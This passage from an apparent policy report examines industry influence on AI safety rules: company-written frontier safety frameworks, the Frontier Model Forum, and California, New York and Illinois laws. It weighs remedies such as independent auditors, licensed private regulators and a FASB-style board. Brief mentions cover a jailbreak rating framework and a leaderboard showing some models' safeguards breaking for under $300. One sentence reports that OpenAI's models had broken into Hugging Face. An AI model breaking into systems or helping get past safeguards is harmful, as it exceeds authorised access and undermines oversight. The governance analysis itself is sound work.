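OpenForum Europe, which works on openness in information technology, welcomed the proposal (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). Opening the system to other organisations could bring in open bodies such as the IETF, whose drafts anyone can read. It could also admit text that a few companies had agreed in a private consortium, which would make forum shopping easier. The outcome will depend largely on the conditions for accepting outside specifications. The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve the proposal, so for now JTC 21 continues under the 2012 rules.

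## Safety frameworks written by the AI companies

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes frontier safety frameworks as guidelines for anticipating and managing risks from the most advanced models. By April 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had each published one. Each company is the only author of the framework it will follow, whereas on JTC 21 a company's engineers have to persuade a committee, and the Commission then checks the text against the AI Act.

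### What a framework contains

A framework starts with capability thresholds. A threshold describes something a model might be able to do that would make the risk intolerable without further protection, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to build and use a biological weapon. The company then tests new models to see whether they have reached a threshold. The Forum's report describes three common kinds of test:

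- A relative assessment compares the new model with an older one that the company already considers safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the company can usually stop there.
- A bottleneck assessment looks for a particular skill whose absence holds attackers back, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work.
- A threat simulation asks novices to carry out a mock version of the main steps of an attack, with and without the model, and measures how much the model raises their success rate.

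Frameworks differ in what they require when a model reaches a threshold. Some list the safeguards the company must have in place. Others require a second assessment of the risk that remains after adding safeguards, and the company uses the results in deciding whether to release the model or develop it further. Some frameworks also set a condition for stopping. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could add safeguards.

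Suppose that 4 of 40 novices complete a simulation unaided and 10 of 40 complete it with the model's help, an increase from 10% to 25%. Whether this counts as "significant" help depends on the threshold the company set in its framework. With groups this small, the gap could be due to chance, so the company also decides how much evidence it needs.

### How members' practice becomes shared guidance

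Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Our mission* describes it as a non-profit funded by its members' fees and overseen by an operating board of their representatives. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists revenue of $3 million for the later year. Four of the six board members ran policy or public affairs work at their companies. Only firms that can develop or deploy frontier models at scale may join, which rules out universities and advocacy groups.

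The Forum brings members' staff together in working groups, sometimes with outside experts, and publishes what they agree on. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 short briefs and five longer technical reports issued by mid-2026. One brief describes an emerging industry consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for stronger safeguards. The Forum describes its report on capability assessments as a "field-wide perspective", but the report draws mainly on members' practices. It also allows any method that rigorously links evidence to conclusions about safety, so its advice to companies is good but rules out little.

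Outsiders have little part in the decisions. When the Forum launched the technical reports, it invited researchers to get in touch. It later opened a formal comment period on a framework for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The framework scores how much a jailbreak unlocks and how easily people can find and use it. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared the framework to the scoring system that security engineers use for software flaws.

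The Frontier Model Forum invited comments on *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* until 21 December 2026. But it had already released version 1.0 with endorsements from five member companies, and it will review the comments "in consultation with our members". It did not promise to publish them or to explain what it rejects, as NIST must for cryptography. The companies have a stake in the scores because a low rating makes a failure of their safeguards look less serious. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and outsiders could repeat that test.

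The Frontier Model Forum's founders had planned for more outside advice. *Our purpose* promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", but the Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the executive director and operating board. The Forum has also taken over a research fund financed by AI companies and philanthropists. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund until the institute closed in 2025.

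The Forum says it does not lobby, but it sends comments to NIST and CAISI, and in June 2026 it testified to a House subcommittee on AI security.

### How frameworks became a legal duty in California

State laws gave the frameworks legal force after companies had resisted a stricter bill. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered only the largest developers. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, large parts of the industry fought even this narrow measure. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) quotes a letter in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the young science of testing as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions for open-source models throughout the bill.

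Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked three experts for advice. The result, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended that the state "trust but verify" by drawing on industry's expertise and establishing robust ways to check companies' safety claims independently.

The next bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), repeats the expert report's wording that policy can "leverage industry expertise, and recognize leading safety practices". An earlier version required annual audits by independent third parties, according to LegiPlex's *Artificial intelligence models*, but the final law requires companies only to describe their approach to using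 third parties. City & State (2025) reported that the bill had changed significantly at the behest of powerful AI developers.

SB 53 applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, security and the company's internal use of its models. The law does not set those thresholds or require any particular test. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

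A company can therefore break the law by breaking its safety promises, but it can also legally replace them with weaker ones. A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, so the law may encourage companies to write vague ones. The EU code, by contrast, lists four risks that every signatory must assess, and it generally requires outside evaluation.

The first of the ten subjects is how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The Forum's main task is to identify best practices, so its texts are obvious candidates. Unlike a European harmonised standard, they give companies that follow them no presumption of conformity. But an official who wants to know what the industry agrees on will probably look first at these texts, which the companies approved.

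### What New York's first version would have required

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the *Guide to the RAISE Act* and the reference page *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describe the first version. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the amended text.

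| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Developers may not deploy them | No such ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
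| Maximum penalty, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |

The ban matters most because, under the first version, a court could have found a model too dangerous to release even if it had passed every test in the company's framework. Under the amended version, the state can penalise a company for failing to follow its framework, but the company still decides what the framework requires.

Hochul's stated reason was that the first bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is a fair criticism of a phrase like "unreasonable risk", though courts routinely apply similar phrases in accident cases. Her opening proposal was almost a copy of SB 53, City & State reported, and legislators then strengthened it. They presumably won the points on which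 New York is stricter than California. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. A new state office, funded by large developers, will administer the law.

By Carpenter and Moss's test, the text clearly moved toward what the industry preferred, but the cause is less clear. Hochul may have responded to companies, or she may have wanted the same rules in both states. If companies did cause the change, it was weak capture, because New Yorkers are still better off with the amended law than with none.

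### Outside audits in Illinois

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It is the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The duties on frameworks and audits begin on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report.

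Companies helped shape the audit rules in an Illinois AI bill. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that amendments clarified who could serve as an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect company secrets. The amendments responded to concerns from Anthropic, Republican senators, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI, a safety advocacy group. When a developer and an advocacy group both want clearer rules, the change is more likely to fix a problem in the bill than to be a concession to the developer. Lawmakers also delayed the start of audits from 2027 to 2028, which gave companies another year without them, though few firms can do the audits yet.

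The audit covers only the company's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the Act. An auditor could report that the company skipped a test it promised in its framework, but seems to have no grounds to object that a threshold is too high.

The company also chooses and pays its auditor. Yew and Judge compare this kind of arrangement to the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated. The evidence on accounting firms is more encouraging, since they pressed for reliable figures when others could sue them over bad accounts. But in Illinois only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The maximum penalty of $3 million is at most 0.6% of a covered company's annual revenue.

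### How companies have revised their own promises

A company that writes its own rules can improve them quickly when it learns something. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework without needing a committee's approval. A European standard on the same subject would have taken years.

Companies can also loosen their rules quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third level of safeguards to exclude sophisticated insiders, shortly before releasing the first model under that level. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards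 fell behind, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. In the same revision, it also promised regular public reports on risk.

Anthropic's argument about rivals may be correct, but it also shows the weakness of a unilateral promise. The commitment to stop was supposed to matter most when the company had the most to lose by stopping, and competition increases that loss as models improve. Anthropic did not need any outside body's agreement to change the commitment.

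Frameworks also reveal little about how well safeguards work. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four developers' models under identical conditions to find the cost of getting each one to reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. This doesn't prove that Google or xAI violated a framework, because a framework may require strong safeguards only once the company decides that a model has reached a threshold. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use, so outsiders can turn industry practice into a standard too.

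### Whether the author should set the threshold

There are two good arguments for company authorship. Developers have run the tests on unreleased models and know which tests give misleading results. Early voluntary frameworks also gave legislators concrete thresholds and tests to require, which they would otherwise have had to invent or do without. SB 53 states that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice" but that not all of them reported consistently, and New York's law says the same.

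The first argument is weaker than it sounds, because knowing how to run a test is different from deciding how much risk the public should bear. Outsiders can also write good tests. For example, SecureBio built a 322-question virology test, available to regulators, with money from the research fund that AI companies and philanthropists had set up.

The main argument against company authorship is that the company sets the threshold it must later meet. A policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), objects that a few powerful developers write the safeguards "with virtually no oversight". It proposes that NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies define hazard levels and the safeguards for each, as the US government does for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Anthropic modelled its safety levels on the biosafety levels for pathogens,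 which laboratories don't set for themselves.

Yew and Judge argue that safety work can help companies resist regulation as well as fail to replace it. They adapt a distinction by the legal scholar Tim Wu between technology that helps companies avoid existing law and efforts to change the law, placing testing in the second group. In their account, companies tell the public that their tests are rigorous, so voluntary commitments based on them are enough. They tell legislators that the science is still young, so binding rules would be premature and governments should fund more research. The research then makes the voluntary system look more scientific. Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's assurance in 2023 that its policy would "not alter current uses of Claude", which suggests that such commitments may require little change from a company.

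They do not claim that the tests are useless or that companies designed them to block laws. This makes their argument easier to defend but also weaker as evidence of capture, since Carpenter and Moss require intent and an effect on policy. There are also several replies to it:

- Both statements about testing can be true. A test can show convincingly that a weak model is far below a threshold and still be unreliable close to it. But companies most need reliable tests close to the threshold, so this reply supports caution about releasing models as much as caution about laws.
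- Independent experts also think the science is immature. Bommasani and colleagues cite the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation, but they conclude that governments should adopt policies that produce better evidence, such as disclosure requirements, and not that they should wait.
- Amodei's letter on SB 1047 also concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, so it is a poor example of outright resistance.
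- Voluntary frameworks did not prevent legislation. Three states turned them into legal duties within a year. OpenAI now asks governments for harmonised transparency rules and stronger public testing, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which it published after its own models had broken into Hugging Face.

The last reply addresses the claim that safety work blocks regulation, but not the claim that it steers regulation toward self-governance. All three states require safety frameworks, and none sets its own threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, and such a standard makes it harder for a fourth state to justify a different law. This preference for rules that resemble what the largest firms already do fits Stigler's theory of regulation, although laws that exempt smaller developers do little to keep out competitors.

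A legislature that set its own thresholds would need specialists who could defend them against the companies' specialists, and CAISI, the obvious federal body for the task, has too few. Until a public body can do this work, legislators could require companies to give notice before they loosen a threshold. Under current laws, a company can publish its reasons up to 30 days after the change, by which time it may already have released a model that the old threshold would have held back.

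## Procedures that limited industry influence, compared

One way to limit an industry's influence over its own rules is for companies to give notice before they loosen a safety threshold. The accounting, internet, safety-code and AI cases contain ten other procedures, and each blocks some routes of influence but leaves others open. The evidence for them varies in strength. The strongest evidence compares similar texts written with and without a procedure, weaker evidence compares one body before and after it adopted the procedure, and the weakest is a single documented case, which this section treats as an anecdote.

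### Publishing comments, drafts and names

A standard setter that publishes every comment, with its reasons for accepting or rejecting it, can't quietly grant a company's request. NIST has had to do this for cryptography since 2016. The rule doesn't cover telephone calls or anything settled before the first draft, and companies can still openly get what they ask for. The SEC publishes the letters it receives and cites them when it changes a rule, yet one study found that it still made more of the changes companies requested than of those academics requested. The study compared groups of commenters, not agencies with and without the rule, so it shows that publication lets outsiders detect influence but not whether it reduces influence.

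Published drafts, minutes and affiliations show when a clause came from the company it would benefit, or when delegates from several countries share an employer. Companies can still agree on a text beforehand in a private consortium, as some makers of mobile network equipment appear to have done. The evidence that openness limits industry influence is anecdotal and mixed. The IETF publicly refused the banks' request on TLS, but the European AI committee, JTC 21, refused the companies' preferred quality management standard in private.

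### Members, money and seats

Full-time members who have left their firms no longer vote on rules that affect their own salaries or clients. Companies can still try to influence appointments, and a legislature can still threaten the board. FASB allows a rough before-and-after comparison. It abolished pooling, a method of accounting for mergers that had caused political trouble for both of its part-time predecessors. But it did so only with an impairment test that companies had proposed, and much else had changed since FASB was founded in 1973.

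A mandatory fee stops companies from punishing a standard setter by withholding donations. FASB withstood pressure from Congress on stock options only after it had such a fee, but by then the accounting scandals had also brought it allies. In 2009, it gave way on fair-value accounting even though it still had the fee.

Balance rules prevent one interest from outvoting the others, but they do little about consultants with undisclosed clients or the few active members who do most of the drafting. Even the one-third limit common in US safety standards might not have stopped the steel companies' recruits from deciding the vote on plastic conduit. Medicine has better evidence on mixed membership, though it concerns professions, not companies. The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) cites five studies in which panels from several disciplines generally made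 more cautious recommendations than panels from one. Doctors who performed a procedure also tended to judge it appropriate in more situations than doctors who did not.

An independent chair keeps a company from controlling the agenda or the answers to questions. The boiler dispute showed that a chairman can use the position to help a manufacturer. The EU's code for general-purpose AI had independent chairs, but they still depended partly on consultants and developers for information. Neither case shows what a different chair would have done.

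Paying consumer groups and trade unions to take part reduces the cost that keeps most outsiders away. But the four organisations that the European Commission funds to do this have no vote and too few specialists. The main evidence that outsiders improve the standards comes from civil society experts on JTC 21, who are judging their own work.

### What medical guidelines show about authors with industry ties

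Clinical guidelines, which advise doctors on when to use a drug or device, offer more direct evidence on co-authorship. The experts who write them often also consult or give paid talks for the manufacturers. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 45 Danish guidelines and found that 135 of their 254 authors (53%) had ties to industry. Only one guideline disclosed any ties.

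*Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020), the main systematic review, pooled four studies covering 86 guidelines. Guidelines with financial conflicts of interest recommended the drug or device 1.26 times as often as those without (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.69), so the data are consistent with anything from 7% fewer favourable recommendations to 69% more. If the central estimate is right, ties to industry produce about one extra favourable recommendation in every nine guidelines.

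When the researchers added advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and literature reviews, the ratio was again 1.26, with a narrower interval (1.09 to 1.44), but they had not planned this analysis in advance. In three studies of 17,816 advisory committee votes, members with financial ties voted to approve a product 1.14 times as often as other members (1.07 to 1.21).

These figures may not measure the effect of the ties themselves. Nejstgaard and colleagues judged the methods of 20 of the 21 studies inadequate, mostly because the studies compared documents about different drugs or patients. A company may also hire experts who already think well of its product. But 11 of the studies counted only disclosed ties, which probably made the difference look smaller than it is. The most reasonable reading is that co-authors with a financial stake tilt a text moderately, though less than critics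 of AI companies often assume.

The review offers less evidence on which procedures help. Guidelines where most authors had ties did not differ detectably from those where a minority did, but there was little data. None of the studies could compare chairs with and without ties. One hint that limits on ties work comes from the US Food and Drug Administration, which tightened its rules for advisory committee members in 2008. A study of later meetings found a weaker link between ties and votes than did studies that included earlier meetings.

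Rules for guideline panels have nevertheless become stricter on paper. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, recommended that chairs have no conflicts, that members with conflicts be a minority and that funders play no part in the work. In 2015 the Guidelines International Network, an association of guideline writers, asked for "all possible efforts" to keep out people with direct financial conflicts (American College of Physicians, *Principles issued for managing conflicts of interest during guideline development*, 2015). Schünemann, Al-Ansary and colleagues (2015), who set out the network's principles, accepted that some panels can't avoid such conflicts. For the *Society of Surgical Oncology Consensus Statement* on a genetic test for melanoma, for example, chairs had to be free of ties to affected companies from six months before their appointment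 until a year after publication, and up to 49% of the other members could have permitted ties.

Many organisations break these rules. In *Analysis of conflict of interest policies among organizations producing clinical practice guidelines*, Brems, Davis and Clayton (2021) checked whether organisations followed their own policies up to 2019. Of 36 with a public policy, 16 required a majority of members without conflicts, and 12 of those broke the rule in at least one of the five guidelines examined. Fifteen barred chairs with conflicts, and ten of those broke that rule. These figures may overstate the breaches because they count every tie that authors declared, including some that the organisation may have considered irrelevant. But *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* had similar findings. Of 41 organisations that required most members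 to be free of conflicts, 25 had issued a guideline whose disclosures showed that this requirement was not met.

### Tests and reviews

An open technical competition removes the need to trust one expert's word, because rivals look for faults in each other's designs. NIST chose AES, a sound cipher, this way, but later accepted the NSA's flawed random number generator without a competition. These are only two cases, but they involved the same agency and similar subjects. Competitions don't suit questions with no clear test of failure, such as how much AI risk is acceptable.

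A public authority that reviews a finished text can reject what conflicts with the law, as the European Commission did with the international standard on managing AI. It can do much less on matters the law doesn't cover. It also needs reviewers who understand the text, and NIST lacked them for the NSA's random number generator.

Review after adoption can undo a concession whose effects appear only in use. The EU's disinformation code became stronger after such a review. But companies can lobby the review too, and by then they have built their practices around the existing text. FASB has twice reopened goodwill accounting without restoring amortisation.

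| Procedure | Route it closes | Route it leaves open | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published comments and reasons | Unexplained concessions | Calls, meetings, influence before the first draft | Comparison of commenters at the SEC; no test of the rule itself |
| Published drafts, minutes, affiliations | Hidden authorship | Agreements made in private consortia | Anecdote |
| Full-time members without ties | Pay and clients | Appointments, shared outlook, political threats | Rough before-and-after (accounting boards, drug committees) |
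| Secure funding | Withheld donations | Threats from the legislature | Before-and-after, with other causes at work (FASB) |
| Balance rules | Outvoting by one interest | Misleading categories, unequal effort | Anecdote for companies; comparison groups for medical disciplines |
| Independent chairs | Control of agenda and answers | Those who brief the chair | Anecdote |
| Open technical competition | Reliance on one expert's word | Questions with no test of failure | Comparison of two cases (NIST) |
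| Paid participation | Cost of attending | No vote, few specialists | Anecdote |
| Review by a public authority | Text that conflicts with the law | Matters the law leaves open, reviewers who lack expertise | Anecdote |
| Review after adoption | Concessions that show only in use | Renewed lobbying, sunk costs | One before-and-after case (disinformation code) |

Several of these procedures fail when nobody in the deciding body can judge a company's claims. Anyone proposing to use them for AI therefore has to explain where people who can would come from.

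### Wei and colleagues' remedies

Wei and colleagues first recommend money and staff for AI expertise in government, universities and advocacy groups, so that officials depend less on what companies tell them. They also suggest independent funding for think tanks and auditors, stricter limits on officials who move to industry, disclosure of lobbying, and a role for outsiders before anyone drafts a proposal.

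Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that disclosure would be enough. One expected a requirement to publish lobbyists' meetings to help only slightly. Wei and colleagues also concede that wider consultation slows policy down, and that limits on job moves can deprive the government of the people who know the technology best. The main objection is that a legislature would have to fund or impose nearly everything on the list, and the companies lobby that legislature too. The government is also far from having the capacity Wei and colleagues have in mind, as the small budget and rapid turnover of NIST's AI centre show.

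### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that the government buy less expertise and rely more on licensed private regulators. Hadfield is an academic at Johns Hopkins University and Clark works for Anthropic. In their scheme, the government sets the required outcome and licenses several private regulators, which compete for customers. Every AI company in the field must hire one of them. The private regulator writes the technical rules, checks compliance and can impose fines. If its customers don't achieve the required outcome, the government can suspend or revoke its licence.

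In one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, which concerns biological weapons, developers of the most advanced models would have to hire a licensed testing company. A panel of government experts would license only companies whose methods justify high confidence that the models don't help an attacker. Elected governments would thus set the goal and leave the method to specialists. Hadfield and Clark do not think more open procedures would make today's standards bodies suitable for this work. They argue that questions such as what counts as unfair bias are political, and that a private committee would have no mandate to answer them even if it had balanced seats and public minutes.

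The main objection is that a private regulator needs customers. Hadfield and Clark themselves point to the credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight and whose ratings failed in the 2008 financial crisis. They answer that the government would have to supervise the regulators strictly, which should be easier than supervising every company because there would be perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

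That answer is weakest for frontier AI, because so few companies develop it. If six developers shared three regulators equally, a regulator that gave one of its two customers a failing assessment would risk losing half its income. If the government revoked that regulator's licence, it would leave two developers without a regulator. Hadfield and Clark accept that a market with only two or three developers could hardly sustain competing regulators.

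Outcomes are also harder to measure for AI than in some of Hadfield and Clark's other examples. A government can count accidents involving self-driving cars, but it can't wait for biological attacks to find out which testing company was careless. It can instead set numerical tests, such as a Chinese standard Hadfield and Clark describe, under which a chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. But a model's responses to known questions are weak evidence of how it would respond to a skilled attacker. The licensing decision would then rest on expert judgement, and the government would again need its own specialists, as Hadfield and Clark acknowledge.

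### Certification in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary private oversight. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify that a developer meets a heightened standard of care. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims, meaning lawsuits for compensation, over harm that users cause by misusing its models. Ball prefers rules for the whole company, including its internal models and research practices, because individual models change too fast.

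The protection gives developers a reason to join and something to lose if they fall short. But a developer would have an interest in choosing the least demanding certifier. Ball's safeguards against such a race to the bottom work only if the government is willing to withdraw a certifier's authority.

A second difficulty is that the reward in Ball's scheme, protection from lawsuits, would weaken the legal pressure on AI companies to be careful and rely on the certifier to replace it. Similar pressure influenced the large audit firms, which pressed FASB harder for reliable figures when more people could sue them. If the certifier were lax, developers could take less care, and people harmed by a misused model could lose the right to compensation.

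### An AI standard setter modelled on FASB

A board modelled on FASB would have a few well-paid, full-time members who had left their companies and sold their shares in them. A compulsory fee on large developers would fund it. It would publish drafts, debate them in open meetings and set the thresholds that companies now set for themselves. A regulator would give its standards legal force, as the SEC does for accounting.

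The main objection is the shortage of experts without industry ties. FASB can recruit from audit firms, investors and thousands of companies, whereas only a handful of companies have trained the most advanced AI models. An executive at an advocacy group told Wei and colleagues that few credible leaders on AI policy have no industry affiliation and would not seek an industry job after government. An AI ethics researcher described asking a small circle of people, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large share had. Beth Barnes, who founded the independent evaluator METR, used to work at OpenAI.

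But FASB allows members to come from industry as long as they cut their ties when they join. A similar rule for AI, with a waiting period before and after service like the surgeons', would leave a much larger pool of candidates. Members would have to give up pay and shares that can be worth a great deal, so their salaries would need to be high.

The Institute of Medicine recommends that guideline panels consult experts who won't cut their industry ties and let them review drafts, but not make them members. The American College of Chest Physicians was less strict in its guidelines on preventing blood clots. It let some clinicians with conflicts take part, but gave the final say on the strength of the evidence to specialists in research methods, who had no conflicts. An AI board could likewise question a company's engineers about a test and let only members who don't work there set the threshold.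 It would still need to know enough to notice when an engineer was wrong.

Even with independent members, the board could be too slow. FASB took 20 years to require companies to expense stock options, and an AI threshold could be out of date within months. The board could publish temporary standards and revise them, but each revision would give companies another chance to lobby. The board would also need a powerful defender, as FASB had in the SEC in 2004. The AI Office could play that role in the EU, but the United States has no federal AI regulator that could.
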